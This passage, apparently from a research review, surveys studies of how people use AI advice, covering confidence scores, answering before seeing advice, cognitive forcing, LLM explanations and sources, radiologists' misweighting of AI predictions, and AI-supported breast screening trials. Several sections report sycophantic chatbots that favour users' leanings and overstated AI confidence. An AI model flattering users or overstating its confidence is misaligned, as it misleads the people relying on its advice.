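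Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found a similar result in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They asked 72 people to guess from eight census facts, such as age and occupation, whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own guess, then chose between it and the AI's. Without a confidence score, they switched to the AI's guess at about the same rate whatever its confidence level. With the score, they switched much more often when the AI's confidence was above 80%. Final accuracy did not improve, because people were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level, including the lowest.

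The experiment also varied the process by having half the participants choose whether to hand the case to the AI without seeing its answer. They used the confidence score as a guide, just as participants who could see the answer did, and again accuracy did not change significantly.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that a confidence score would improve decisions if people had enough contextual information, but their data do not support this. Half of their participants knew that their model did not use marital status, the most informative of the eight facts, but this made no significant difference to how they used the AI. It was a weak test, though. The model was only about one percentage point less accurate without that fact (83% against 84%), so knowing it gave them little advantage. The experiment was also small, with nine people in each of its eight groups.

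The evidence that the score must be accurate is more direct. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports an experiment in which people misused advice 41% of the time when the AI overstated its confidence, compared with 28% when its confidence was accurate. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI noticed the problem. A bank would therefore have to check the scores itself, but it could check them only on the loans it granted.

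A confidence score, like an explanation, is a feature of the agent, but it is more closely tied to the process because a bank can base rules on it. For example, the bank could send every application with a confidence score below 70% to a second officer.

### Advice at once or after a first answer

People who see a number or a diagnosis early tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Wrong advice can strongly sway even specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right but 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build up the system's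 credibility, so the drop may be larger than in ordinary work.

One possible remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at a pet healthcare company. Each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the image. The other eight recorded provisional findings first, then saw the AI's assessment and could revise their findings.

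| | Advice at once | Advice after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Findings on which the final answer matched the AI** | 91% | 89% |
| **Overall accuracy (AI alone: 94%)** | 91% | 90% |
| **Accuracy on clearer findings, AI right** | 96% | 94% |
| **Accuracy on clearer findings, AI wrong** | 62% | 66% |
| **Images for which the radiologist called the AI useful** | 36% | 17% |

"Clearer" findings are those on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least. On these, answering before seeing the AI's advice protected radiologists somewhat against wrong advice but also reduced some of the benefit of right advice. The overall difference in accuracy was not significant, but accuracy is a blunt measure here because only 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who reported nothing would have scored 93%.

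The more striking result is that the second group hardly used the AI. They changed 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers after seeing its advice, so the advice can have altered their accuracy by at most 0.7 of a percentage point. Asking for a first answer left the AI with almost no influence. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that this is because reopening a finished case takes effort and people are generally reluctant to reverse a decision.

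Early advice also affected when radiologists wanted help from a colleague. When they saw something that the AI had not flagged, those with immediate advice asked for a second opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% in the other group. For critical findings, the rates were 22% and 9%. The AI may have prompted them to consult somebody, but these figures are uncertain because there were so few participants, some of whom never asked for a second opinion. For critical findings, the order of advice made little difference to whether radiologists accepted the AI's flags (67% with immediate advice, 65% without), perhaps because they looked harder when an animal's life might depend on it.

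Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so the extra step added no measurable time. Yet those who answered first rated the AI 2.5 out of 7 for making them faster, compared with 4.2 in the other group. If an organisation adopted the procedure, staff might resent it for slowing them down even if it didn't.

Changing the order of advice is a small process change. Everyone kept the same job, no second person joined, and nobody learned what happened to the animals.

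### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed an idea from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor's first impression. Such devices are called cognitive forcing functions. The researchers tested three of them online with an AI that explained its advice:

- **Update:** people answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
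- **On demand:** people saw the advice only if they clicked a button.
- **Wait:** the advice appeared after 30 seconds.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to remove to cut the most carbohydrate, and what to replace it with. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. Other groups saw the same explained advice straight away, in some cases with a confidence score, or had no AI. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove. The last row is an estimate calculated for this report from the other two rows, given that the advice was wrong for a quarter of the meals.

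| | No AI | Explained advice at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All meals** | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **Meals with wrong advice** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Meals with right advice (implied)** | 40% | 72% | 67% |

With forcing, people were more than three times as accurate when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse on those meals than people without an AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because an implied gain of 19 points on a quarter of the meals roughly balanced an implied loss of 5 points on the rest. Forcing made people more sceptical of both good and bad advice, as a first answer did for the radiologists. It would be worth using in a job where the AI's errors are unusually harmful, or where the AI is wrong more often.

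People rated the forcing designs as more complex. Average trust and liking were slightly lower, though not significantly. Across all the designs, people tended to handle wrong advice best when they liked and trusted the system least. Buçinca and colleagues did not report how long each design took, but a 30-second wait per application would take up to 20 minutes a day for an officer who decides 40 applications.

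The benefits varied with how much participants enjoy mental effort, a trait known as need for cognition. When the advice was wrong, forcing raised the share who chose both ingredients correctly from 2% to 11% in the half who enjoy mental effort more. In the other half, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. But both halves became much better at choosing which ingredient to remove, so the size of the gap depends on the measure. The half that gained more liked forcing less than ordinary advice, while the other half rated the two about the same.

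The three designs did not differ significantly, so it is unclear which kind of friction works best. A newer experiment suggests that the content of the interruption matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. A design called Assumptions, which directed attention to the plan's argument, reduced overreliance most and did not add to mental load, though users thought another design, WhatIf, was more helpful.

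### Fluent reasons from a language model

The AI in most of the older experiments produced a label, a score and perhaps some highlights. A language model by default writes a paragraph of reasons, which usually reads well whether or not the answer is right.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", a fictional AI whose text the researchers had generated with GPT-4o. Theta was right half the time. Its answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both.

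| Theta's answer came with | Followed right answer | Followed wrong answer | Joint accuracy, Theta 50% right | Joint accuracy if Theta were 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing else** | 67% | 78% | 45% | 63% |
| **Explanation** | 78% | 83% | 48% | 72% |
| **Sources** | 73% | 68% | 53% | 69% |
| **Explanation and sources** | 80% | 77% | 52% | 74% |

People readily followed wrong answers because the researchers had chosen hard questions, which fewer than half of a pilot group could answer. Explanations made people more likely to follow both right and wrong answers, as they had for beer reviews. Sources raised the rate at which people followed right answers by 6 points and lowered the rate for wrong answers by 10.

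The last two columns apply the measured rates to AIs of different accuracy. With an unreliable model, sources alone give the best result. With a reliable one, explanations help just because they get people to agree with it. The final column is only illustrative, since people who learned that Theta was usually right would presumably follow it more often, and always following it would give a better result than any row in the table. Even so, a design tested on a weak model may be the wrong choice for a strong one.

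Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. The benefit probably came mainly from those who did, since 45 people wrote that they had overruled Theta because a source contradicted it. When Theta was wrong, people given sources without an explanation also spent about half a minute longer on the question. Links are part of the AI's design, but they also change the joint process for people who open them, who can then check the AI's answer.

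Contradictions in the explanations also helped people reject wrong answers. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One of them gave Brazil 213 million of the continent's 430 million people, which is about half. People followed wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. This protection may not last, since a better model would probably contradict itself less often when explaining its remaining errors.

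### Conversation and agreement

A person can question a chatbot, which might expose weak reasoning or give the AI more chances to persuade. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites earlier work in which dialogue led people to rely on AI more appropriately than fixed explanations did, and other work in which it led them to over-rely on the AI when it was wrong.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested the use of dialogue to explain an AI's predictions about loan applications, with 306 people. Participants judged whether an applicant was creditworthy, then saw the AI's prediction and could change their minds. Some explored the reasons for the prediction on a dashboard. Others asked about them in a chat, for example which facts mattered most or what change to the application would reverse the prediction. Both groups overrelied on the AI, and this was worse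 when a language model ran the chat. The researchers attribute this to an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand something after hearing it explained.

Everyone in that experiment gave a first answer before seeing the AI's advice, but these lay participants still overrelied on it. The same procedure had left veterinary radiologists almost uninfluenced by an AI. The radiologists had professional judgements to defend, while the loan participants had little reason to trust their own, so asking for a first answer may leave experienced staff too resistant to advice and inexperienced staff too reliant on it.

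Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which is known as sycophancy. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied its effects across 1,510 people and 30 kinds of decision, from investing money to estimating a tax bill. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or first chatted with an AI for up to four minutes. The AI was clearly sycophantic, as 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's leaning.

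Conlon and Schwardmann found that chatting with an AI brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would push people further towards their initial leanings. On tasks with a correct answer, chatting also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann think the AI's useful information outweighed its flattery. When they instructed the AI to be more agreeable, the moderating effect shrank, and choices no longer differed significantly from those made without a chat. Participants also found the more agreeable version less useful.

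This is good evidence against the fear that an ordinary chatbot hardens people's views, at least in short conversations about unfamiliar problems. People may respond differently when their own conduct is in question. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that a sycophantic AI made people surer that they had been right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. They also trusted the AI more and were more inclined to use it again. But the study measured intentions rather than choices and, as Conlon and Schwardmann point out, it compared the sycophantic AI with one that avoided flattery, so it does not show whether people would have done better with no AI.

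Here, as elsewhere, people's attitudes may not match their choices. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, after talking to another person, or without advice. Participants judged the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but also more sycophantic, and their donations did not differ.

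Conversation also complicates the distinction between changing the AI and changing the process. A conventional credit model gives the same prediction whether or not the officer has already made up her mind, but a chatbot may respond differently if it knows her view. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the suggested opening message revealed which way the person was leaning, and the AI tailored its arguments accordingly. Asking an officer for her own view first might therefore protect her from anchoring but also lead the chatbot to agree with her. The bank could avoid this by having her record her view where the chatbot cannot read it, which would change the process but not the model.

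Timing is also harder to control when advice arrives throughout a task. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a voice-based system that made suggestions while physicians were still questioning a simulated patient. Such advice can affect which questions the physician asks, and therefore what evidence she has when she decides. Standard experiments cannot detect this effect because they give all participants the same complete set of facts at the start.

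## Radiologists reading chest X-rays with AI predictions

Most participants in the experiments on explanations and confidence scores were laypeople who had no information about a case beyond what the AI had. Besides the image, a radiologist often has the referring doctor's notes and the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether professional radiologists could combine such contextual information with an AI's predictions. On average the predictions didn't help them, and the experiment was designed in a way that lets us explain why.

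### The experiment

The 227 participants mostly worked for companies that read X-rays remotely for American healthcare providers. They assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. In the four conditions, they saw the X-ray alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both.

The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier trained on about 224,000 X-rays. It gave a probability for each of several conditions, and the radiologists knew that it used only the image. For each patient, the radiologist moved a slider to show how likely they thought a condition was, then recommended for or against treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs (airspace opacity) and abnormalities around the heart.

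Most participants saw each patient once. Another 33, at a Vietnamese hospital group, read X-rays of the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. A further 35 read X-rays of 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. These repeated readings show how each radiologist's assessment of the same X-ray changed.

Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the study used the judgments of five chest specialists at another hospital, Mount Sinai, as the standard. A condition counted as present if their average probability for it was above 50%. "Accuracy" therefore means agreement with these experts, and an AI that correctly predicted a condition all five had missed would be scored as wrong. The main results held under several other standards, including one that kept only the cases where the experts clearly favoured one answer.

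### When predictions helped and when they harmed

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The measure of accuracy was the area under the curve, the chance that a reader gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. The AI scored 0.85, while guessing scores 0.5. A statistical formula that combined each radiologist's unaided judgement with the AI's prediction scored 0.88, so modest synergy was possible.

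When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's narrowed by 18%. Their accuracy did not improve significantly, and readings took about 4% longer. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, did improve accuracy. It reduced the average distance from the experts' verdict by 4%, or only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The AI predictions had roughly no effect on average, but they helped in some cases and did harm in others. They helped radiologists when the AI gave a probability close to zero, and worsened their performance when it gave one in the middle of the range. They also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, and harmed the performance of those who would have been confident that the condition was absent. High AI predictions were too rare to support firm conclusions.

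Radiologists who used the predictions correctly would not do worse, on average, in any part of the range, because they could ignore uninformative predictions. The harm therefore suggests that radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own incorrectly.

### Underweighting and correlation neglect

Agarwal and colleagues describe the combination with a formula for odds. A probability of 80% is the same as odds of 4 to 1, or simply 4. Let *O* be the odds that a radiologist gives a condition before she sees the AI's prediction. Let *L* be the strength of the prediction as evidence, meaning how many times more often the AI makes that prediction for patients with the condition than for patients without it. Her new odds are then *O*′, where

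log *O*′ = *b* log *L* + *d* log *O*.

This is the same as multiplying *L* to the power *b* by *O* to the power *d*. In correct (Bayesian) updating, the weights *b* and *d* are both 1, so she multiplies her odds by *L*. She must also work out *L* for patients whose X-rays look to her the way this one does, because her odds already reflect what she saw.

The formula separates two mistakes. The first is underweighting, which the paper calls automation neglect. Here *b* is smaller than *d*, so the radiologist gives the AI's evidence less weight than her own. The second is correlation neglect, in which she gets *L* wrong. She uses the strength of the prediction across all patients, as if she had not yet looked at the X-ray, and so counts some of the evidence twice. The paper's broader term for this is signal dependence neglect.

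The radiologists made both mistakes. The model version with correlation neglect fitted their answers far better than the versions without it, with a misfit score of 3.25 against 32.22 and 29.27. Its estimates were *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88. At that value of *b*, a prediction that should multiply the odds by 4 multiplies them by only about 1.4.

People can underweight an AI's predictions because they underrate the AI or because they overrate their own information. Interviewed by Krass (2025) for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*, Moehring contrasted the radiologists with fact-checkers in another experiment he had worked on. The fact-checkers sometimes overrode AI predictions made with 95% confidence, mostly because they overrated their own information. The radiologists judged the value of their own readings about right but undervalued the AI's predictions.

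### Why double counting does harm

Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a condition before anyone looks at the X-ray. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the probability at 80%. The AI also gives 80%, based on the same shadow. If she treats the two judgements as independent, she multiplies odds of 4 to 1 by 4 and gets 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. But this counts the shadow twice, and the evidence still supports only 80%.

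She would reach about 83% with the weights estimated for the real radiologists. Underweighting the AI happens to offset most of the double counting in this case. Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore backfire if they kept treating its evidence as new, because giving it full weight would bring her answer back to 94%.

Underweighting alone can't make advice harmful. A radiologist who judges correctly what the AI adds, but gives it too little weight, moves in the right direction and stops short. If she moves far enough to change her decision, someone who gave the advice its full weight would have changed it too. The worst outcome is that she wastes good advice. (Giving an AI too much weight can do harm, but that is the opposite of what these radiologists did on average.)

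Correlation neglect can lead a radiologist to move her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. She looks at an X-ray and thinks the probability is 30%, and the AI then predicts 25%. Assume that the AI has taken account of everything she noticed and more, so that 25% is correct. She should then lower her estimate. But 25% is triple the odds of the usual 10%, so if she treats the prediction as new evidence, her estimate rises from 30% to 39% under the estimated weights.

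That could change the patient's care. Judging by their choices, the radiologists considered a false alarm about half as bad as a missed condition, which makes follow-up worthwhile when the probability of the condition is above one third. At 30% she would have recommended no follow-up, but at 39% she recommends it, even though the probability for this patient should be 25%.

Seeing an AI prediction between 20% and 60% raised the radiologists' average probability, although correct updating or underweighting alone would have lowered it. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the repeated readings by the effect correlation neglect should have on each.

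| Effect of treating the prediction as new evidence | Share of readings | Observed change in error |
|---|---|---|
| **Moves the radiologist the right way, and not too far** | 25% | −0.095 |
| **Moves her the right way, but perhaps too far** | 52% | +0.032 |
| **Moves her the wrong way** | 23% | +0.042 |

Error here is the distance between the radiologist's probability and the experts' verdict, which is either 0 or 1. The three changes, weighted by their shares, add up to about +0.002, so the average barely moved.

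The model predicts the direction of each change correctly but not always the size. In the top row, it predicts an improvement of 0.018, about a fifth of the actual improvement. The researchers also did not preregister this part of the analysis, which assumes that a radiologist's reported probabilities capture everything her reading has in common with the AI's. The evidence for correlation neglect is therefore good, but the exact weights are less certain. The weights are also averages across radiologists, 48% of whom did better with the AI.

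### How much the evidence overlaps

The harm from double counting depends on how much of the AI's evidence the person already has. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A patient flagged by one of them has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both flag the patient using separate evidence, the chance rises to 83%. If the AI's flag just repeats the doctor's, the chance is still 6.5%, and a doctor who doesn't realise this may treat a patient who is very likely healthy.

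Their general model has a large pool of small clues. The person has some of the clues and the AI has some, and the overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person also has. She knows how informative each source is but treats them as separate, so she makes the mistake of correlation neglect without underweighting. Her average squared error is

1/*T* + 2λ*A*/*T*², where *T* = *P* + *H* + *A*.

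*P*, *H* and *A* are the amounts of information in the radiologist's prior knowledge, her evidence and the AI's evidence. The left-hand term is the error she would have if nothing overlapped, and the right-hand term is the penalty for overlap. The table applies the formula to a radiologist with *P* = *H* = 1, whose error without the AI is 0.50.

| AI's information (*A*) | AI alone | Radiologist with AI, 20% overlap | Radiologist with AI, 80% overlap |
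|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| **1.2** | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| **4** | 0.20 | 0.21 | Not possible |

(The last cell is empty of a number because 80% of such an AI's clues would be more than the radiologist has.)

With little overlap, even a weak AI helps the radiologist, and the pair outperforms either one alone until the AI becomes much better than she is. With 80% overlap, a weak AI makes her perform worse and a somewhat stronger AI does better alone than with her, so the two should not work together at any level of AI performance. Amin and colleagues prove that an AI of any strength helps the person if the overlap is below one half, and that a weak AI harms her if it is above one half. Synergy is impossible above a higher limit, 75% for the radiologist in the table.

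They also conclude that, as AI improves, it will inevitably do better alone than with a person who keeps neglecting the overlap. I would not extend "inevitably" to radiology — 

the model itself lets the AI draw only on clues it can reach. If the radiologist has a clinical history that the AI can't read, the AI may run out of new clues before it overtakes the pair.

### When people and AI make the same mistakes

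A radiologist and an AI that use the same evidence also tend to make the same mistakes, which limits even a perfect method of combining their judgements. Suppose each is right on 80 of 100 X-rays. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about 4, so somebody who always knew which of them to believe could get about 96 right. If both are wrong on 15, that person could get at most 85 right.

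Methods for combining a radiologist's reading with an AI's prediction can't always identify which one is right. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) analyse rules that combine two answers using each side's confidence. In their model, no such rule beats the better side once the two sides' errors are correlated strongly enough. Their simple formula for that threshold applies only to people and AIs that are barely better than guessing, so it gives no usable cut-off for radiologists. The result also doesn't cover discussion, which can produce an answer neither side started with.

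People also often don't know how good the AI is at their particular task. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when such a person can be sure of doing better with an AI than without it, which guarantees augmentation but not synergy. If the person's errors and the AI's are uncorrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, the person needs to know only that the AI's predictions have at least some minimum relation to the truth. If their errors tend to go the same way, the guarantee requires a better AI, a less accurate person, or both. Someone who knew exactly how the AI's errors related to their own could gain from any new information the AI had.

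Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5. The correlation between their errors was 0.96 (out of a maximum of 1) for questions about future events and 0.22 for the results of 43 social science experiments. These were forecasts rather than diagnoses, but the results suggest that a general-purpose language model doesn't automatically make different errors from humans.

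### Giving each case to one reader

If radiologists misuse the AI's predictions, a hospital can withhold them. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if the hospital used each prediction to decide whether the case should be read by the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. The best choice minimises the cost of errors plus the cost of the radiologist's time, which they put at $10 per patient.

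Suppose a missed diagnosis costs $1,000 and, for a certain range of AI predictions, having a radiologist decide instead of the AI would avoid the equivalent of two missed diagnoses per hundred cases. Her reading is worth $20 per case, so she should do it. If a missed diagnosis costs $400, her reading is worth only $8 per case and the AI should decide.

For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should take on more cases, up to 51%, and read most of them without the AI. This arrangement reduces the cost of errors and saves about $4.90 per case compared with radiologists reading every case alone.

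Few cases go to a radiologist with the AI because that works best for hardly any range of predictions. When the AI is nearly certain that a condition is absent, its prediction helps the radiologist, but the AI alone does better still. When its prediction is uncertain, the radiologist does better without seeing it. Few cases are shared because radiologists make mistakes in combining the evidence. If they combined it correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with the AI.

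Nobody has tried this arrangement with the radiologists in the study, though screening programmes have begun to try AI triage on patients. A radiologist who knows that the hospital sends her the cases the AI was unsure about may read them differently, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge. Her job would also consist largely of doubtful X-rays, the kind of leftover work that designers should avoid under Herrmann's sociotechnical principles.

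### Who should assign the cases

The arrangement uses the AI's prediction to sort the cases. A hospital could instead let radiologists choose which cases to hand over, but experiments with other tasks suggest that this would lose much of the benefit. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) gave online workers 100 photographs to classify, each with ten possible labels. Some worked alone, and others could pass any image to an AI without seeing its answer. The researchers also calculated what would happen if the AI passed images to a person whenever its confidence was below people's average accuracy.

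| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| **People alone** | 71.7% |
| **People, who can pass images to the AI** | 74.0% |
| **AI alone** | 77.0% |
| **AI, which passes doubtful images to people** | 87.0% |

The option to delegate didn't significantly improve people's results. The AI's accuracy rose by ten points when it passed images to people who were less accurate than it was, and only three of the 146 people it was paired with made its results worse. Delegating also helped when the researchers blurred the images, which cut the AI's own accuracy to 54%. Passing on the images it was less than 50% sure of raised its accuracy by nine points.

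People did not seem to be avoiding the AI. In another experiment, Fügener and colleagues asked 453 people to rate their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. They advised one group to keep only the images they rated 4 and delegate the rest to the AI, and enforced this rule for another group. Delegation rose from 13% of images to about 34%. But accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7% with the advice and 77.5% with the enforced rule, about the same as the AI alone. In a further experiment, telling people the right answer after each image made no difference.

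Fügener and colleagues blame a lack of metaknowledge, meaning that people don't know what they know. On images that fewer than 70% of people could classify, neither certainty nor delegation varied with the difficulty of the image. That supports their explanation, but people did have some sense of their own accuracy. Those without a rule were right on 43% of the images they kept with a certainty rating of 1, and on 87% of those they kept with a rating of 4.

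Shared mistakes probably also explain some of the disappointing result. The person, the AI or both were right on 89.9% of images, compared with about 93.5% if their errors had been independent. Some of the images that people sensibly passed to the AI must have been hard for it too.

These experiments support letting the AI sort the cases, though radiologists may know their own limits better than the online workers who classified photographs. In later work that Agarwal and colleagues cite, radiologists with a more accurate idea of their own ability gained more from AI assistance. The experiments don't test whether radiologists should see the AI's prediction, because nobody in them received the AI's answer as advice.

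A later model gives such advice a larger role. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025), in *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, calculated how to divide images between people and AI when human time is limited. In their model, the AI should decide the easy images, people should decide the hard ones alone, and people should use the AI's help when the two are about equally good. Agarwal and colleagues' results agree on the easy and hard images but leave few for people to decide with the AI's help. The difference may come from the task, since the value of that help depends on how well people use it.

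### Training radiologists, or training the AI for them

The two other remedies Moehring suggested to Krass were to teach people to combine evidence better and to build AI that concentrates on what people miss. The radiology experiment provides little evidence about how much teaching could help. Participants saw 50 example X-rays with the AI's output and had to pass a comprehension test. About 60% had used some radiology AI before, though not necessarily one like this. But participants did not go on to work with the AI for months and learn where it went wrong, so the experiment can't settle whether people learn from feedback on shared decisions.

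A little evidence supports building AI around what people miss. Byun and Wilder tried several prompts meant to make GPT-5's errors less like people's. Only the prompt asking for contrarian reasoning made the correlation between GPT-5's errors and people's negative, and only for the social science experiments. GPT-5's own forecasts became less accurate, yet combining them with the human forecasts gave a slightly better result than before. A hospital that chose an AI only for its accuracy could therefore pick one that works less well with its radiologists.

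Newer AI could change the radiology results in either direction. CheXpert used only the X-ray, so radiologists could add information from the clinical history. A model that also used the history would probably be more accurate, but it would rely on more of the same evidence as the radiologist, leaving her less to add and more opportunity to count the same fact twice.

Finally, the cases were historical, so no patient's treatment depended on a reading. Carelessness does not seem to explain the results, because participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the X-rays, and offering some participants a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. But a bonus does not replicate legal liability or responsibility for a patient, and either might change how much a radiologist defers to an AI.

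## Breast cancer screening with a changed reading procedure

The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment combined AI predictions badly with their own readings, and the rest of their work stayed the same. In breast cancer screening, by contrast, adding AI meant changing the process, because programmes already had rules for how several radiologists share a decision. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, an AI's risk score determined how many radiologists read each examination. The radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. This is strong evidence that a redesigned joint process can work, but the researchers introduced the AI and the new procedure together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

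### Two readers and a meeting

Screening programmes regularly invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Very few of these women have cancer, and a radiologist can easily miss the signs, so European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram.

In Germany, the two radiologists work independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests such as ultrasound. In southern Sweden, the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment, and either can refer a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decide together.

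Double reading was already a collaboration process before AI, with rules about order, information and authority. It also takes a lot of radiologists' time. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, radiologists do about 2,300 extra readings for each extra cancer found, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

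Lång and colleagues list several ways to fit an AI into this procedure. It could replace one of the two readers, clear low-risk examinations by itself, send high-risk ones to the consensus meeting, or recall some women automatically. Researchers in this field have clearly thought about process, perhaps because they already had a definite procedure to change.

### The Swedish procedure, step by step

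The trial is called MASAI, for Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence. Its AI-supported procedure worked as follows:

1. After a radiographer took the images, the hospital's computer system randomly assigned the examination to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading.
2. In the AI-supported group, a commercial system called Transpara gave the examination a risk score from 1 to 10. The scale was meant to put about a tenth of examinations at each score.
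3. Examinations scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scoring 10 went to two. The system also flagged the riskiest 1%.
4. The radiologist saw the score and read the images without further help.
5. For scores of 8 to 10, she then turned on marks that highlighted suspicious areas.
6. She cleared the woman, recalled her or referred the case to a consensus meeting. Her instructions were to recall the flagged 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

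The procedure therefore gave radiologists one kind of advice before they looked at the images and another afterwards. Lång and colleagues showed the score first because they expected it to make radiologists more willing to clear low-risk examinations and more careful with high-risk ones. They describe this as taking advantage of the bias that AI introduces.

Sixteen radiologists took part, most of them very experienced. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's examinations to read, so the same people worked under both procedures. Only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. When the software failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the examination as usual.

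### What the trial found

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the interval cancers, those diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

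| | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Women** | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| **Cancers found at screening** | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| **Women recalled** | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| **False alarms** | 772 | 765 |
| **Readings by radiologists** | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| **Interval cancers per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| **Share of cancers that screening caught (sensitivity)** | 80.5% | 73.8% |

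The increase in detection was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 51%. The increase in recalls was not.

Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome because they generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. The researchers decided in advance to accept up to 20% more of them in the AI-supported group. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the new procedure stayed within that limit. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast* states that AI support reduces later diagnoses by 12%, but the trial did not establish any reduction.

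One reader was usually enough because of how the cancers were distributed across risk levels. In their interim analysis, Lång and colleagues counted the cancers that screening found at each level among the first 40,000 women in the AI-supported group.

| Risk score | Women | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1–7** | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| **8–9** | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
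| **10** | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The second reader thus spent her time on the 7% of examinations that contained 85% of the cancers.

All the readings took place at one centre, with one AI product and one make of X-ray machine. Swedish radiologists also recall few women by international standards, so the result may not carry over to programmes that recall more.

### Germany's tags and warnings

The German study, PRAIM, kept both readers and changed what they saw. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Radiologists could use their usual software or a viewer from the company Vara, which helped to run the study. The Vara viewer had two AI features:

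- **Normal tag:** The worklist labelled 57% of examinations as normal before anyone read them.
- **Safety net:** If a radiologist cleared an examination that the AI rated highly suspicious, the viewer warned her, showed her the area and asked her to reconsider.

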